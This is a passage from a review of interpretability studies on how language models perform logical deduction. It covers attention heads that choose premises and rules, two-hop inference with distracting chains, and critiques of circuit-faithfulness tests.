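KB = {N, P, L, I, J, G}
=> Validate(KB, Question='G') = True
```

This solution is a breadth-first search, which uses older facts before newly derived ones. A depth-first search would follow the newest fact, so it would use L in the second step and leave P for later. J turns out to be a dead end.

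### The tokens the models are least sure of

A chain like this contains many tokens, and most of them are easy to predict. To find the difficult ones, Nguyen and colleagues gave the models 50 prompts with nine solved examples each and recorded the probability of every token in the last five solutions. They called a token uncertain if its probability was below 0.8. Most of the uncertain tokens were of three kinds:

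- **Choosing a premise.** In the second step above, the model has to write P or L after the opening bracket.
- **Stopping the choice of premises.** In the third step, after L, it can close the bracket and apply Rule3, or add I and apply Rule4.
- **Choosing a rule.** Once the premises are fixed, it has to write the number of a rule that they satisfy.

The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, and it fits an older result. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced the ProntoQA benchmark and found that the largest GPT-3-type model could usually carry out a deduction but had trouble picking the right step when several were available.

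Nguyen and colleagues reason that a model that gets these tokens right will probably get the whole chain right. That seems fair for this format, but uncertainty here is only partly about logic. Both P and L are valid premises for the second step, and only the solved examples show which one to use. A model that could identify every valid inference but hadn't learned the search order would still be uncertain at this point.

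The choice of tokens also leaves out the step that most resembles an inference, which is writing the conclusion, L, after "F(KB['N'], Rule1) =>". The models are usually confident about such tokens, so the study doesn't look for the heads behind them. The computation here may be little more than copying the end of Rule1, but high confidence alone doesn't make it trivial. The resulting circuits mostly show how a model directs its search, and show less about how it draws a conclusion once it has picked the premises and the rule.

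### Four ways to corrupt the prompt

For each kind of choice, Nguyen and colleagues generated pairs of prompts that have the same structure but require different tokens at the position being studied. The problems use random capital letters, as in the other circuit studies.

| What changes in the prompt | Choice scored | Heads found at the changed text | Heads found just before the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
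| A fact that the solution uses | Which premise to pick | Read facts | Select the premise |
| Two rules, so that a second premise is needed | Whether to stop adding premises | Read rule conditions | Match conditions with known premises |
| The condition of a rule that the solution uses | Which rule to apply | Read rules | Select the rule |
| The search order in the solved examples | Which premise to pick | Read the search order | Follow the search order |

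The experiment is a form of denoising, scored by how much the probability of the clean prompt's token rises:

$$\text{AIE} = \text{mean}\big[P_{\text{patched}}(t) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(t)\big].$$

AIE stands for average indirect effect. The researchers patch each head in two places, which gives the last two columns of the table. A head is labeled a reading head if patching it at the changed text matters, and a decision head if patching it at the token before the choice matters. The labels depend on where the patch works, not on what the head attends to.

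The fourth corruption, the most original, changes only the order in which the solutions use each problem's rules and facts, so a head that responds to it must carry information about the procedure. That information could still be fairly simple, such as "use the most recent letter in the list".

The third corruption isolates rule choice less well. In the paper's printed example, "If O then U" becomes "If P then U", and the right rule changes from Rule2 to Rule5, but the premise written just before the rule number also changes, from O to M. If the other pairs are like this one, a head could score well on rule choice by passing on the letter the model has just written, without checking any rule's condition.

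### Reading heads and decision heads

In all four models, the reading heads are concentrated in earlier layers than the decision heads. As with the order of stages that Chen and colleagues reported, some of this ordering is unavoidable, because information from the facts must pass through later layers to reach the point where the model chooses.

Among the decision heads, those that match rule conditions come first, in the middle layers, then heads that follow the search order, and then heads that select premises and rules. Nguyen and colleagues call this a temporal structure and compare it with human reasoning, in which people check a rule's condition before applying it. The comparison is a little loose, because the researchers measured these heads at different tokens. The model writes the premise first, then stops or continues, and then writes the rule number. It runs through all its layers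 for each token, so a middle-layer head at one token and a late-layer head at another aren't necessarily two stages of one computation.

The paper also lists stopping as a separate last stage in this order. But the heads that match rule conditions are the ones found in the stopping experiment, so it is unclear which heads the last stage refers to.

Rule choice depends on very few heads. In Llama, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule number by more than 30 percentage points on average, and restoring the best heads in the Qwen models raised it by more than 12. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a few specialised heads are enough because the premises the model has already written nearly determine the rule. In the small example above, for example, N satisfies only Rule1.

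The study doesn't divide these figures by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so they aren't shares of the total effect. They therefore don't show whether Llama relies more on a single head than Qwen does.

### The network of heads

To see how the heads work together, Nguyen and colleagues used path patching on pairs of the five strongest heads for each role. They ran the clean prompt with the earlier head's output corrupted and recorded the later head's resulting output. They then put only that recorded output into a second clean run and measured the drop in the probability of the right token.

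Here the corrupted signal can pass through any number of heads between sender and receiver, whereas the version that Wang and colleagues used in GPT-2 small blocks these indirect paths. A link in the network therefore shows that one head's output affects another's, but the effect may be indirect.

In Llama, information about rule conditions passes from heads 11.12 and 12.3 to head 19.12. The strongest receivers for rule choice are in layers 17 and 28, and those for premise choice are in layers 18 and 30. (The paper also lists links from heads in layers 11 and 12 to head 11.4. As printed this can't be right, since a head receives nothing from its own layer or a later one.)

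Many heads serve more than one step. In Llama, heads 10.1, 10.2 and 11.12 read facts, rules and rule conditions, and head 17.24 contributes to several of the decisions. Llama mostly shares its reading heads between steps, whereas the Qwen models mostly share their decision heads. Overlap among the reading heads is expected because two of the corruptions change letters in rule conditions and a third changes a letter in the facts, so a head that picks up whichever letter is at its position would respond to all three. Nguyen and colleagues describe such heads as polysemantic (having several functions), but one general function would also explain the results.

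### Removing the heads

To test whether the models need these heads, the researchers knocked out the top ones by setting their outputs to zero. They used five heads per role in Llama and Qwen and eight in Phi-4, which has more heads in total. The reading and decision heads for one kind of choice make up about 1% of a model's heads, and those for all three kinds make up about 3%. For comparison, the researchers also knocked out a random 3% of heads and averaged the results over three draws.

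The score on the letter problems was the proportion of correct steps. Intact, Qwen3-8B scored roughly 65% and Llama roughly 50%. Removing the heads for any one choice lowered the score more than removing three times as many random heads, and removing all three groups brought every model close to zero.

The heads also matter for problems written in sentences. In ProofWriter, a model must use rules such as "Rough things are blue" and "All rough, blue things are nice" to decide whether a statement like "Gary is red" is true, false or unknown. ProntoQA is similar but has only two possible answers. The scores for Phi-4 after the knock-out can be compared with those of the intact model with the same prompt format, which come from Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*.

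| Benchmark | Phi-4 intact | Phi-4 without the heads | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 99.4% | 44.6% | 50% |
| ProofWriter | 76.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% |

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the model still writes in the right format, but its chains are wrong and its final answers are mostly guesses. Both scores are slightly below chance. If the tests used the team's usual 500 and 600 problems, each score is a little over two standard errors below chance, so some chains probably ended without a usable answer.

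This transfer is the best evidence in the study that the heads are not tied to single letters. The researchers chose the heads on synthetic problems, then found that Phi-4, which had solved nearly all of ProntoQA, needed them to do so. The other models behaved similarly. Both benchmarks used the symbolic format, however, so the heads could be tied to that format. Testing the same problems with ordinary written reasoning would show whether they are.

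The researchers also didn't knock out the separate group of heads tied to the fourth corruption, which reads and follows the search order. They removed only the heads for choosing premises, stopping and choosing rules, so the claim that higher layers coordinate a search algorithm depends on patching alone.

The attention-intervention paper strengthened heads instead of removing them. It increased the attention between each rule's tag and its text in 7% to 20% of the heads, chosen by the shape of their attention patterns. On ProofWriter, Qwen3-32B improved from 79.7% to 82.5%, while Phi-4 stayed at 76.3%. Applying the method to every head also helped the two 32-billion-parameter models, so the gain is weak evidence that the chosen heads were the right ones.

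### Whether the heads are specific to logic

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in many subjects. If the heads were used only for deduction, removing them should lower MMLU scores no more than removing random heads. This was roughly true when the researchers removed one group at a time, but removing all three groups lowered scores substantially more than removing the same number of random heads. The paper's introduction describes this drop as slight, but the results section does not.

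Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models also use their deductive heads to recall and apply knowledge. It seems at least as likely that these are general heads for finding information in the prompt, which deduction requires often. To apply a rule in this format, the model has to find a letter, then the rule that contains it, then the rule's tag. Nguyen and colleagues designed the format partly to strengthen induction-head behaviour, and Maltoni and Ferrara found that their small model deduced largely with mechanisms of this kind. Answering a multiple-choice question also requires finding information in the prompt, for example to match an answer with its letter.

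A better control would keep the format without the logic. It would remove the same heads, give the model a numbered list of names and telephone numbers, and ask it to copy out several entries in a set order. If the model failed at this too, the heads would be lookup heads. As with Chen and colleagues' ablations, the random baseline can't show whether the heads perform logic or lookup, because the selected heads are influential by definition.

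The knock-out is also a harsh test because the researchers zeroed the heads at every token, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its answer. Aside from the general problems with zero ablation, this removes whatever else the heads do in the rest of the text, including the solved examples. The patching experiments had linked each head to one function at one position, so zeroing a decision head only at the token before the choice would test that function more fairly.

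In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) looked for attention heads that carry information from written reasoning to the answer when the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B solves mathematical word problems. Patching single heads had no meaningful effect, but patching a set of them together moved the model towards the output it gives after reasoning in writing. When they zeroed these heads, the model got more answers wrong and also had trouble producing numbers, putting the answer in its proper place, and keeping the solved example separate from the new problem.

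In the symbolic format, every solved example has its own Rule4 and its own list of letters, so a model with the last kind of confusion could keep the format perfectly and still get every step wrong. Nguyen and colleagues observed this pattern, and the near-zero step accuracy is strong evidence that the models need these heads for the task. Checking which rules and letters the damaged models write would help show why. If these often come from the solved examples, the heads may mainly keep the problems separate.

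### Heads that emerge in reasoning post-training

Many current models are trained further to reason at length before answering. Most known circuits for logical inference are in models without this training, such as GPT-2 and Gemma-2, so the existing studies couldn't have found any heads it might add.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared models before and after such training, mainly on competition mathematics. They estimated the importance of each connection in the model from gradients, kept the strongest ones as a circuit, and called a head emergent if it was in the circuit only after training. The result depended on the method:

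- **Distillation**, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, kept about two thirds of the original heads in the circuit and added many new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning examples also added many heads, most of which stayed until the end of training.
- **GRPO**, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, changed fewer heads in the main Qwen model. They came and went during training, roughly in step with the reward.
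- **Qwen3-8B**, which can answer with or without a long thinking phase, had no heads used only for thinking. It used more heads with thinking switched off.

Tests of whether the new heads matter gave mixed results. Removing them from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing them raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The effect was much clearer after ordinary fine-tuning, where removing about ten emergent heads sharply lowered scores on every benchmark, often to nearly zero.

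Park and colleagues' method of building circuits may also exaggerate the number of new heads. For a reasoning model, the clean prompt included the opening of its own answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted prompt included the opening of the original model's answer. Some emergent heads may respond to this change in style and contribute little to solving the problem.

Other work suggests that post-training makes new use of what the base model already contains. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders an earlier step. A vector taken from the base model's activations made the fine-tuned model backtrack but did not make the base model do so. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues more generally that the base model already has the mechanisms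 for reasoning and that post-training mostly teaches it when to use them.

These results make it likely that a circuit found before reasoning training partly survives it, but the same heads may no longer determine the answer. None of the three studies examined a logic circuit. The closest comparison is between the models Nguyen and colleagues studied, because the Qwen3 models had reasoning training and Llama-3.1 did not. Reading heads come before decision heads in both families, but the families differ in which heads they share between steps. That difference could come from the reasoning training or from other differences in how Alibaba and Meta built their models. Running the same patching experiments on a Llama model and its distilled reasoning version would separate these explanations, because both start from the same weights.

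## Two-step inference when the prompt contains distracting facts

The syllogisms that Kim and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium contain one chain of premises, so a model can find the answer without checking that the premises connect. Adding a second, unrelated chain makes that shortcut much less likely to work. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that pretrained models which solve the one-chain problem do little better than chance when a distracting chain is added.

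### One question, two families

With names filled in, one of their prompts might look like this:

> Ben is the father of Jack. Luke is the father of Mark. Jack is the father of Paul. Mark is the father of John. Therefore, Ben is the grandfather of

The answer is Paul. Guo and colleagues call Ben the source, Jack the bridge (the middle term of a syllogism) and Paul the end. Luke, Mark and John form the distracting chain. Other templates are about mothers, cities and countries, languages, biological families and time zones. The place and species names are invented, which limits how much a model can rely on real-world knowledge.

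Llama-2-7B answers correctly when the prompt contains only one chain. Adding a second chain roughly halves the probability it gives to the right ending in all four topic areas. Guo and colleagues then tested prompts with up to five chains, using 1,000 prompts for each number of chains. The right ending stayed about as probable as the average wrong one. Guessing uniformly among the endings would give each a probability of 50% with two chains, 33% with three and 20% with five.

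Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B when the prompt contained one distracting chain. With more distracting chains, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 did somewhat better than Llama-2-7B, and OLMo did somewhat worse.

These figures are average probabilities and don't show what happens on a single prompt. The order of the chains is random, so a model that always copied the last ending would also be right one time in two, three or five, depending on the number of chains. "Guessing" fairly describes the averages, but on each prompt the model may give one ending a clearly higher probability for reasons unrelated to the question.

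All four models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024. Redwood Research reports that GPT-4 scored 9.7% and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on a different task, answering two-hop questions from memorised facts without written reasoning.

### A small model that first guesses

To see how such guessing could work, Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. It has MLPs, but skipping them hardly changed its accuracy. Every sequence contains five chains in shuffled order, written as bare tokens. With only two chains, the family problem above would become

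> A B D E B C E F A

Each premise is a parent token followed by a child token, such as A B. The last A is the question, and the answer is C.

In about the first 400 training steps, the model learns to pick the end of a chain, but not which chain is the right one. In the second layer, each child attends equally to all the parents before it and copies them. In the third layer, the final A attends equally to all the children. Each child raises its own logit and lowers the logits of the parents it copied. B and E are children in one premise and parents in another, so their positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. C and F are never parents, so the model splits its probability between them.

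This is close to the shortcut of dropping repeated letters in Kim and colleagues' syllogisms. Here a model learned a similar shortcut through ordinary training. The shortcut was enough to rule out the bridges but not to choose between chains. Adding a distracting chain to the syllogisms would therefore be a useful test of the circuit in GPT-2 Medium.

The cancellation is only approximate. At step 400, an ending raised its own logit by 7.14 and lowered an earlier bridge's logit by 1.55, so it took several later tokens to cancel one bridge. By step 2,000, the two effects had grown to 11.50 and 4.80 even though the model had stopped guessing, which suggests that part of the old mechanism remained alongside the new one.

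### Looking up the bridge, then the end

At around step 800, accuracy jumps and soon reaches nearly 100%. The model now follows the chain one premise at a time:

1. **Layer 1.** Each child copies its parent. The first B now carries the information that A came before it, and C carries the information that B came before it.
2. **Layer 2.** The final A looks for a token that carries A. It finds the first B and copies B to the end of the sequence.
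3. **Layer 3.** The last position now looks for a token that carries B. It finds C and outputs it.

Guo and colleagues call this a sequential query. Layers 1 and 2 together work like an induction head, and layer 3 does a second lookup using the result of the first. A chain with $k$ hops would need $k+1$ layers.

The model could instead link the premises while reading them, by looking up the first B when it reaches C and copying A from it. It could then get from the final A to C in one step. Earlier theoretical work had proposed this method, which Guo and colleagues call a double induction head. The number of layers it needs grows only logarithmically with $k$, but for two hops both methods take three layers, and the trained model used the sequential one. In Hong and colleagues' terms, the sequential method is lazy reasoning, because the model links the premises only after it has seen the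 question.

Guo and colleagues explain the sudden jump with a simplified model that has just three adjustable numbers, one for the strength of each lookup. Write $\tilde S(u,M) = e^u/(e^u+M)$ for the share of attention that goes to a token with attention score $u$ when $M$ other tokens score zero. Their equations then reduce to

$$w_1 = \tilde S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = \tilde S(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = \tilde S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N).$$

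Here $w_1$ is the attention from a child to its parent, $w_2$ from the question to the bridge, and $w_3$ from the question to the end. $N$ depends on the length of the sequence. All three strengths start at zero. If $N$ is 23, the length of the training sequences, $w_1 w_2$ is initially about 0.0009, so increasing $\gamma$ has almost no effect. Each lookup contributes very little until the ones before it work, and after that they reinforce one another.

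In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then fell sharply as all three strengths rose together. Guo and colleagues conclude that the lookup causes the jump, and that guessing accounts for the slow improvement that comes before it in the transformer but not in the simulation. The simulation shows that a three-part lookup is enough to produce a jump, but it is less convincing as proof of what happened in the transformer because it includes only the lookup. Blocking one of the transformer's lookups during training would be a more direct test.

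### What fine-tuning shows about Llama

If Llama-2-7B is at the guessing stage, a little training on the task might push it into the lookup stage. A lookup should work with any number of distracting chains, so Guo and colleagues predicted that a model trained with one would also handle more. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, for 1,000 steps of four prompts. That is about four passes through the prompts, but very little training compared with pretraining. Afterwards, the model gave the right ending a high probability even with five chains.

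This result supports the prediction and rules out methods that only work with two chains. But the evidence about the mechanism is indirect, because Guo and colleagues did not patch or ablate any heads in the pretrained models. They chose not to search for a circuit, partly because researchers dispute the validity of circuits and partly because they expected too many heads to be involved. The fine-tuned Llama could instead be using the double induction head, which would also work with extra chains, or some third method.

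I'd be even more careful about the guessing stage.

 

The evidence is weaker there because some templates are worded in a way that makes guessing easier. The biology prompts use "The genus [B] belongs to the family [C]" and end with "[A] is classified under the family". "The family" precedes both endings but never a bridge, so ordinary induction heads would split the answer between the endings without cancelling anything. The time-zone template has the same property. Only the templates about parents use the same wording for both premises, so they are the best place to look for the small model's guessing mechanism in Llama.

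### Why Mistral and Gemma cope with a distracting rule

Hong and colleagues' propositional problem also contains a distracting rule, yet Mistral-7B solved 70% of the "or" problems and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Guo and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-7B | Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B |
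| Solved examples | None | Six for Mistral-7B, four for Gemma-2-9B |
| Wording | Sentences with names | Rules and facts with single letters |
| Where the question leads | To the bridge, and from there to the answer | To the rule that contains the answer |
| What the model writes | The conclusion | A proof that starts with a premise |
| Score | Average probability of the right ending | Share of correct proofs |

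Model size probably doesn't explain the gap, since most of these models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Scoring may explain part of it. If a model gave the right ending a 52% probability and the wrong one 48% on every prompt, its score on Guo and colleagues' measure would be close to chance, even though the right ending was always more likely. Comparing the two probabilities on each prompt would show whether scoring contributes to the gap.

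The number of lookups probably matters more. Mistral does best on questions about the one-premise rule, where matching a single letter leads directly to the rule that contains the answer. In the family problem, matching Ben leads only to Jack, so the model has to do a second lookup from Jack.

Models of this size can still make two-hop inferences. Qwen3-8B solved most of Chen and colleagues' two-hop problems when the facts came first, but those problems had no competing chain. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models could also combine two invented facts without written reasoning when both were in the same prompt. Llama-2's difficulty seems to be following two links while ignoring similar ones.

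The solved examples are the other strong candidate explanation. They show Mistral and Gemma which answer format to use and, possibly, that the question determines which rule matters. Testing all the models on the family problem with and without examples would separate the effect of the examples from that of the number of lookups.

### Whether examples create a mechanism or strengthen one

Examples in a prompt can't change a model's weights, but they might change which heads it uses. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this on pattern completion, a simpler task that involves no premises or deduction. The prompt contains three-word patterns made from unrelated words, and the model has to complete the last pattern. In an ABA pattern, such as "stone, lamp, stone", the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second.

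Wessel followed a circuit with three stages, which other researchers had already identified in larger models:

- Abstraction heads, at the third word of each example, record which earlier word it repeats.
- Induction heads of a more abstract kind, at the end of the prompt, predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads fetch the word that has this role.

Gemma-2-2B completes 17% of ABA patterns correctly after one example and 99% after ten. Much the same heads matter throughout, and the effect of individual heads grows up to eightfold. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are similar. Qwen3-4B fits this trend less well, because the effect of its leading induction-stage head falls from 2.20 after one example to 1.67 after ten. Wessel measured these effects only on prompts that the models answered correctly, so the measurements don't show whether the circuit is active when a model fails.

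The patching experiments avoid that problem by using all the prompts. Wessel took the outputs of the circuit's heads from a ten-example prompt and put them into a one-example prompt:

| Patched into Gemma-2-2B, one example | Accuracy on ABA |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% |
| All three stages | 88% |
| Retrieval heads only | 67% |
| Induction-stage heads only | 71% |
| Induction-stage heads only, from a prompt with different words | 54% |
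| Random heads outside the circuit | 9% |

Part of the rise from 17% to 88% may come from inserting the answer directly, because the two prompts share their final words and retrieval heads carry the word that the model should write. Wessel replies that inserting the answer should give 99%, the accuracy with ten examples. That doesn't follow, since a patch could insert the answer too weakly for the model to write it every time. The 54% from a prompt with different words is better evidence, because that prompt can supply the rule but not the answer.

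Even with no examples, patching the later two stages raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Wessel also averaged the outputs of 29 heads on ten-example prompts into a single vector, multiplied it by 25, and added it to the residual stream of a prompt without examples. Accuracy reached 86%, but only 13% when the retrieval heads were ablated. With the vector at its normal strength, accuracy reached only 2%. The later heads can evidently use the signal before any example has appeared, but they needed a very strong one.

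For pattern completion, examples seem mostly to strengthen heads that already work together. The same could be true of the solved examples in Hong and colleagues' prompts, and even of Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning, since a pretrained Llama already has induction heads that could perform each lookup. Neither group tested this. One could test it for fine-tuning by patching activations from the fine-tuned Llama into the original on the family problem, one head at a time. If patching a few heads made the original model choose Paul over John, the later parts of the lookup were probably there before fine-tuning.

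## How well the circuit tests hold up

In the logic studies, researchers patch heads to find a circuit, ablate heads to test it, and usually describe each head by where it attends. Other groups have tested these methods directly, mostly on simpler tasks such as copying a sequence or choosing between two names. Their results weaken claims that particular heads make up the circuit for a task more than they weaken claims about the steps a model carries out.

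### Faithfulness scores depend on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested published circuits with small changes to the test. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. For example, some studies ablated whole heads and others single connections, and they differed in what they replaced the ablated activations with.

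The main example is Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small, which chooses between two names. Its published faithfulness of 87% comes from a test that replaced the heads outside the circuit with their average outputs. But Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections, so Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside it instead. The median score rose to well over 100%. This isn't an improvement, because it means that the circuit alone favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model does. The circuit therefore leaves out something that normally narrows that margin.

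Several other changes moved the score too:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages over more prompts | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Higher |
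| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher than with the receiver first |

The scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average does not show. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers probably come from prompts where the full model has almost no preference, since the score divides by that preference.

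Dividing by the full model's preference on each prompt would be a bigger problem for the syllogism circuit. GPT-2 Medium chooses the wrong letter on a third of the prompts, so its preference is probably close to zero on many of them. Kim and colleagues avoided dividing by tiny numbers by measuring the average logit difference. That average can't show whether the circuit and the full model agree on each prompt, but counting the prompts on which both choose the same letter would show how often they do.

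Miller and colleagues also studied a toy model with a known algorithm. Its designers compiled its weights from a program instead of training them. The model outputs the fraction of preceding characters that are x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys the positional information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under the second test. Three automatic search methods recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to find the circuit and to define the correct circuit.

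The choice of ablation method also affects the logic circuits. With zero ablation, the Gemma-2-9B circuit would have been larger, because it would also have needed the heads that read the solved examples. The reported circuit's score of 94% can't be compared with the full recovery in GPT-2 Medium, where the researchers used mean ablation.

### Different connections with the same function

If two sets of prompts lead to different circuits, the model may be using two mechanisms, or it may be using one that the search method represents as two circuits. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested these two explanations on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

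Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers divided the words into four bands by how common they are in Pythia's training text and added a mixed control set. They extracted three circuits per set in each model, using fresh prompts each time, for a total of 75. The search method, ACDC, tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a chosen threshold.

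Circuits from different bands differed only slightly more than circuits from the same band, so most of the variation came from repeating the search. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different bands shared an average of 36.6% of the connections that appeared in either, compared with 38.5% for two circuits from the same band. Across all five models, this gap ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

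To test whether the small remaining difference mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five sets and added those unique to one frequency band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. The connections unique to one band were therefore useful for copying words of any frequency. In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three of the five sets alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

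A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two real mechanisms. One cue signalled that the model should copy from the prompt, and another that it should use a memorised table. Separate ablations in six models confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and use of the table depended on MLPs. The circuits found for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

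The circuits in the main experiment aren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. The pattern mostly reversed on a second task, subject–verb agreement, where circuits again transferred well between bands.

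The important heads were much more stable than the connections, which may be the more useful finding for the logic studies. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the standard induction pattern belonged to the part of the circuit that every set shared. If this carries over to logic, a second search in GPT-2 Medium might well find head 11.10 again but with different connections to the other heads.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also measured how much keeping whole components improves a test's result. The researchers took the connections common to all five sets and restored every outgoing connection of the components involved, including those the search had rejected. Accuracy rose by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest.

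The sufficiency tests in the logic studies keep whole heads, so they are a fair test of a list of heads but not of the connections drawn between them. Gemma-2-9B would still score 0.94 if information passed between its 13 heads by a route missing from the circuit diagram. Checking the connections requires path patching or a version of the sufficiency test that ablates connections.

The copying study covers only one model family, and its circuits come from prompts without solved examples, whereas Hong and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both included them. It also keeps or removes each connection at all token positions at once, so it could miss cases where two circuits use the same connection at different positions. In the logic circuits, the token position where a head acts is often essential to its role.

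### Circuits that hardly overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) went further by searching for circuits that differ as much as possible. This is a different group from Chen, Yan and colleagues, who studied the eleven propositional rules. Their main experiments use GPT-2 small and the task with two names. A circuit must work with every other connection set to zero, which is stricter than setting the rest of the model to its average.

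Their method trains an on/off switch for each connection. To find a second circuit after a first one, $R$, it adds a penalty for reusing connections:

$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

Here $E$ is the set of all connections, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability that connection $e$ is switched on. The rest of the training objective rewards circuits that solve the task, use few connections, and leave the remainder of the model with little ability to solve the task.

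The search produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the correct name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the distinct connections in the two circuits. On the other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammar, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Across 20 searches on the name task, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

For the name task, the overlap is about twice the roughly 46 connections that two random sets of these sizes would share, though the paper describes such overlaps as close to chance. The penalty also accounts for much of the difference between the circuits. When the researchers changed only the random starting point, two circuits for the name task overlapped by 18.5%.

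The two circuits overlap by 64.2% in their heads and MLPs. However, each circuit uses around 70% of the model's components, and random sets that large would overlap by about 54%. This overlap therefore doesn't establish whether the circuits share a small group of important heads.

How much circuits overlap also depends on what they are required to reproduce. Using a different search method, Chen, Jin and colleagues compared circuits that had to match the model's whole output distribution with circuits that only had to get the answer right. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 34% under the first requirement and 6.4% under the second. The logic studies mostly compare the score of one letter with that of another, which is a weak requirement. Requiring the circuit to reproduce the probabilities of all the letters would probably rule out many alternatives.

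Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why several circuits should exist. Suppose that each connection adds a fixed vector to the model's scores, and that a circuit's effect is the sum of these vectors. If a model has $E$ connections and a circuit uses $n$ of them, there are $\binom{E}{n}$ possible circuits. The number of effects that one can tell apart is at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2nB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D},$$

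where $B$ is the largest contribution of a single connection, $\delta$ is the smallest difference that counts, and $D$ is the number of prompts times the number of scored answers. If there are more circuits than distinguishable effects, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. Testing on few prompts and scoring only two letters keeps $D$ small and makes such coincidences more likely.

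The counting argument shows only that two circuits match each other. The theorem assumes that they also match the full model, and real transformers aren't linear in this way, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

One experiment produced a circuit of just three connections. They run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. The circuit alone produces the right name 86.7% of the time.

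This small circuit shows that testing a circuit in isolation can be misleading. Nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so where it attends can't depend on the words in the prompt. It can distinguish the two names only by how often or where they occur. Wang and colleagues had listed this head, 10.7, as one of two that push the full model away from the right answer. With everything else switched off, a head that lowers the score of every name it reads would lower the repeated name's score most, leaving the other name with the higher score. This explanation is an inference from the list of connections, but if it is right, the circuit solves the task by the same shortcut that would solve the syllogisms, while the full model uses the head for something else.

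The researchers then removed one or more of the three connections from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so they conclude that no single connection is necessary. But removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the names, even though more than 32,000 other connections were still active. If the normal model were running many independent circuits in parallel, most of them should have kept working without those two connections. The study is therefore strong evidence that researchers can extract several working circuits from a model, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses them all.

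### Attention patterns as evidence

Researchers often infer a head's role from its attention pattern. For example, a head that attends from the end of the prompt to the right answer looks like one that copies the answer. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether heads identified this way matter to the task. The study covers four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters.

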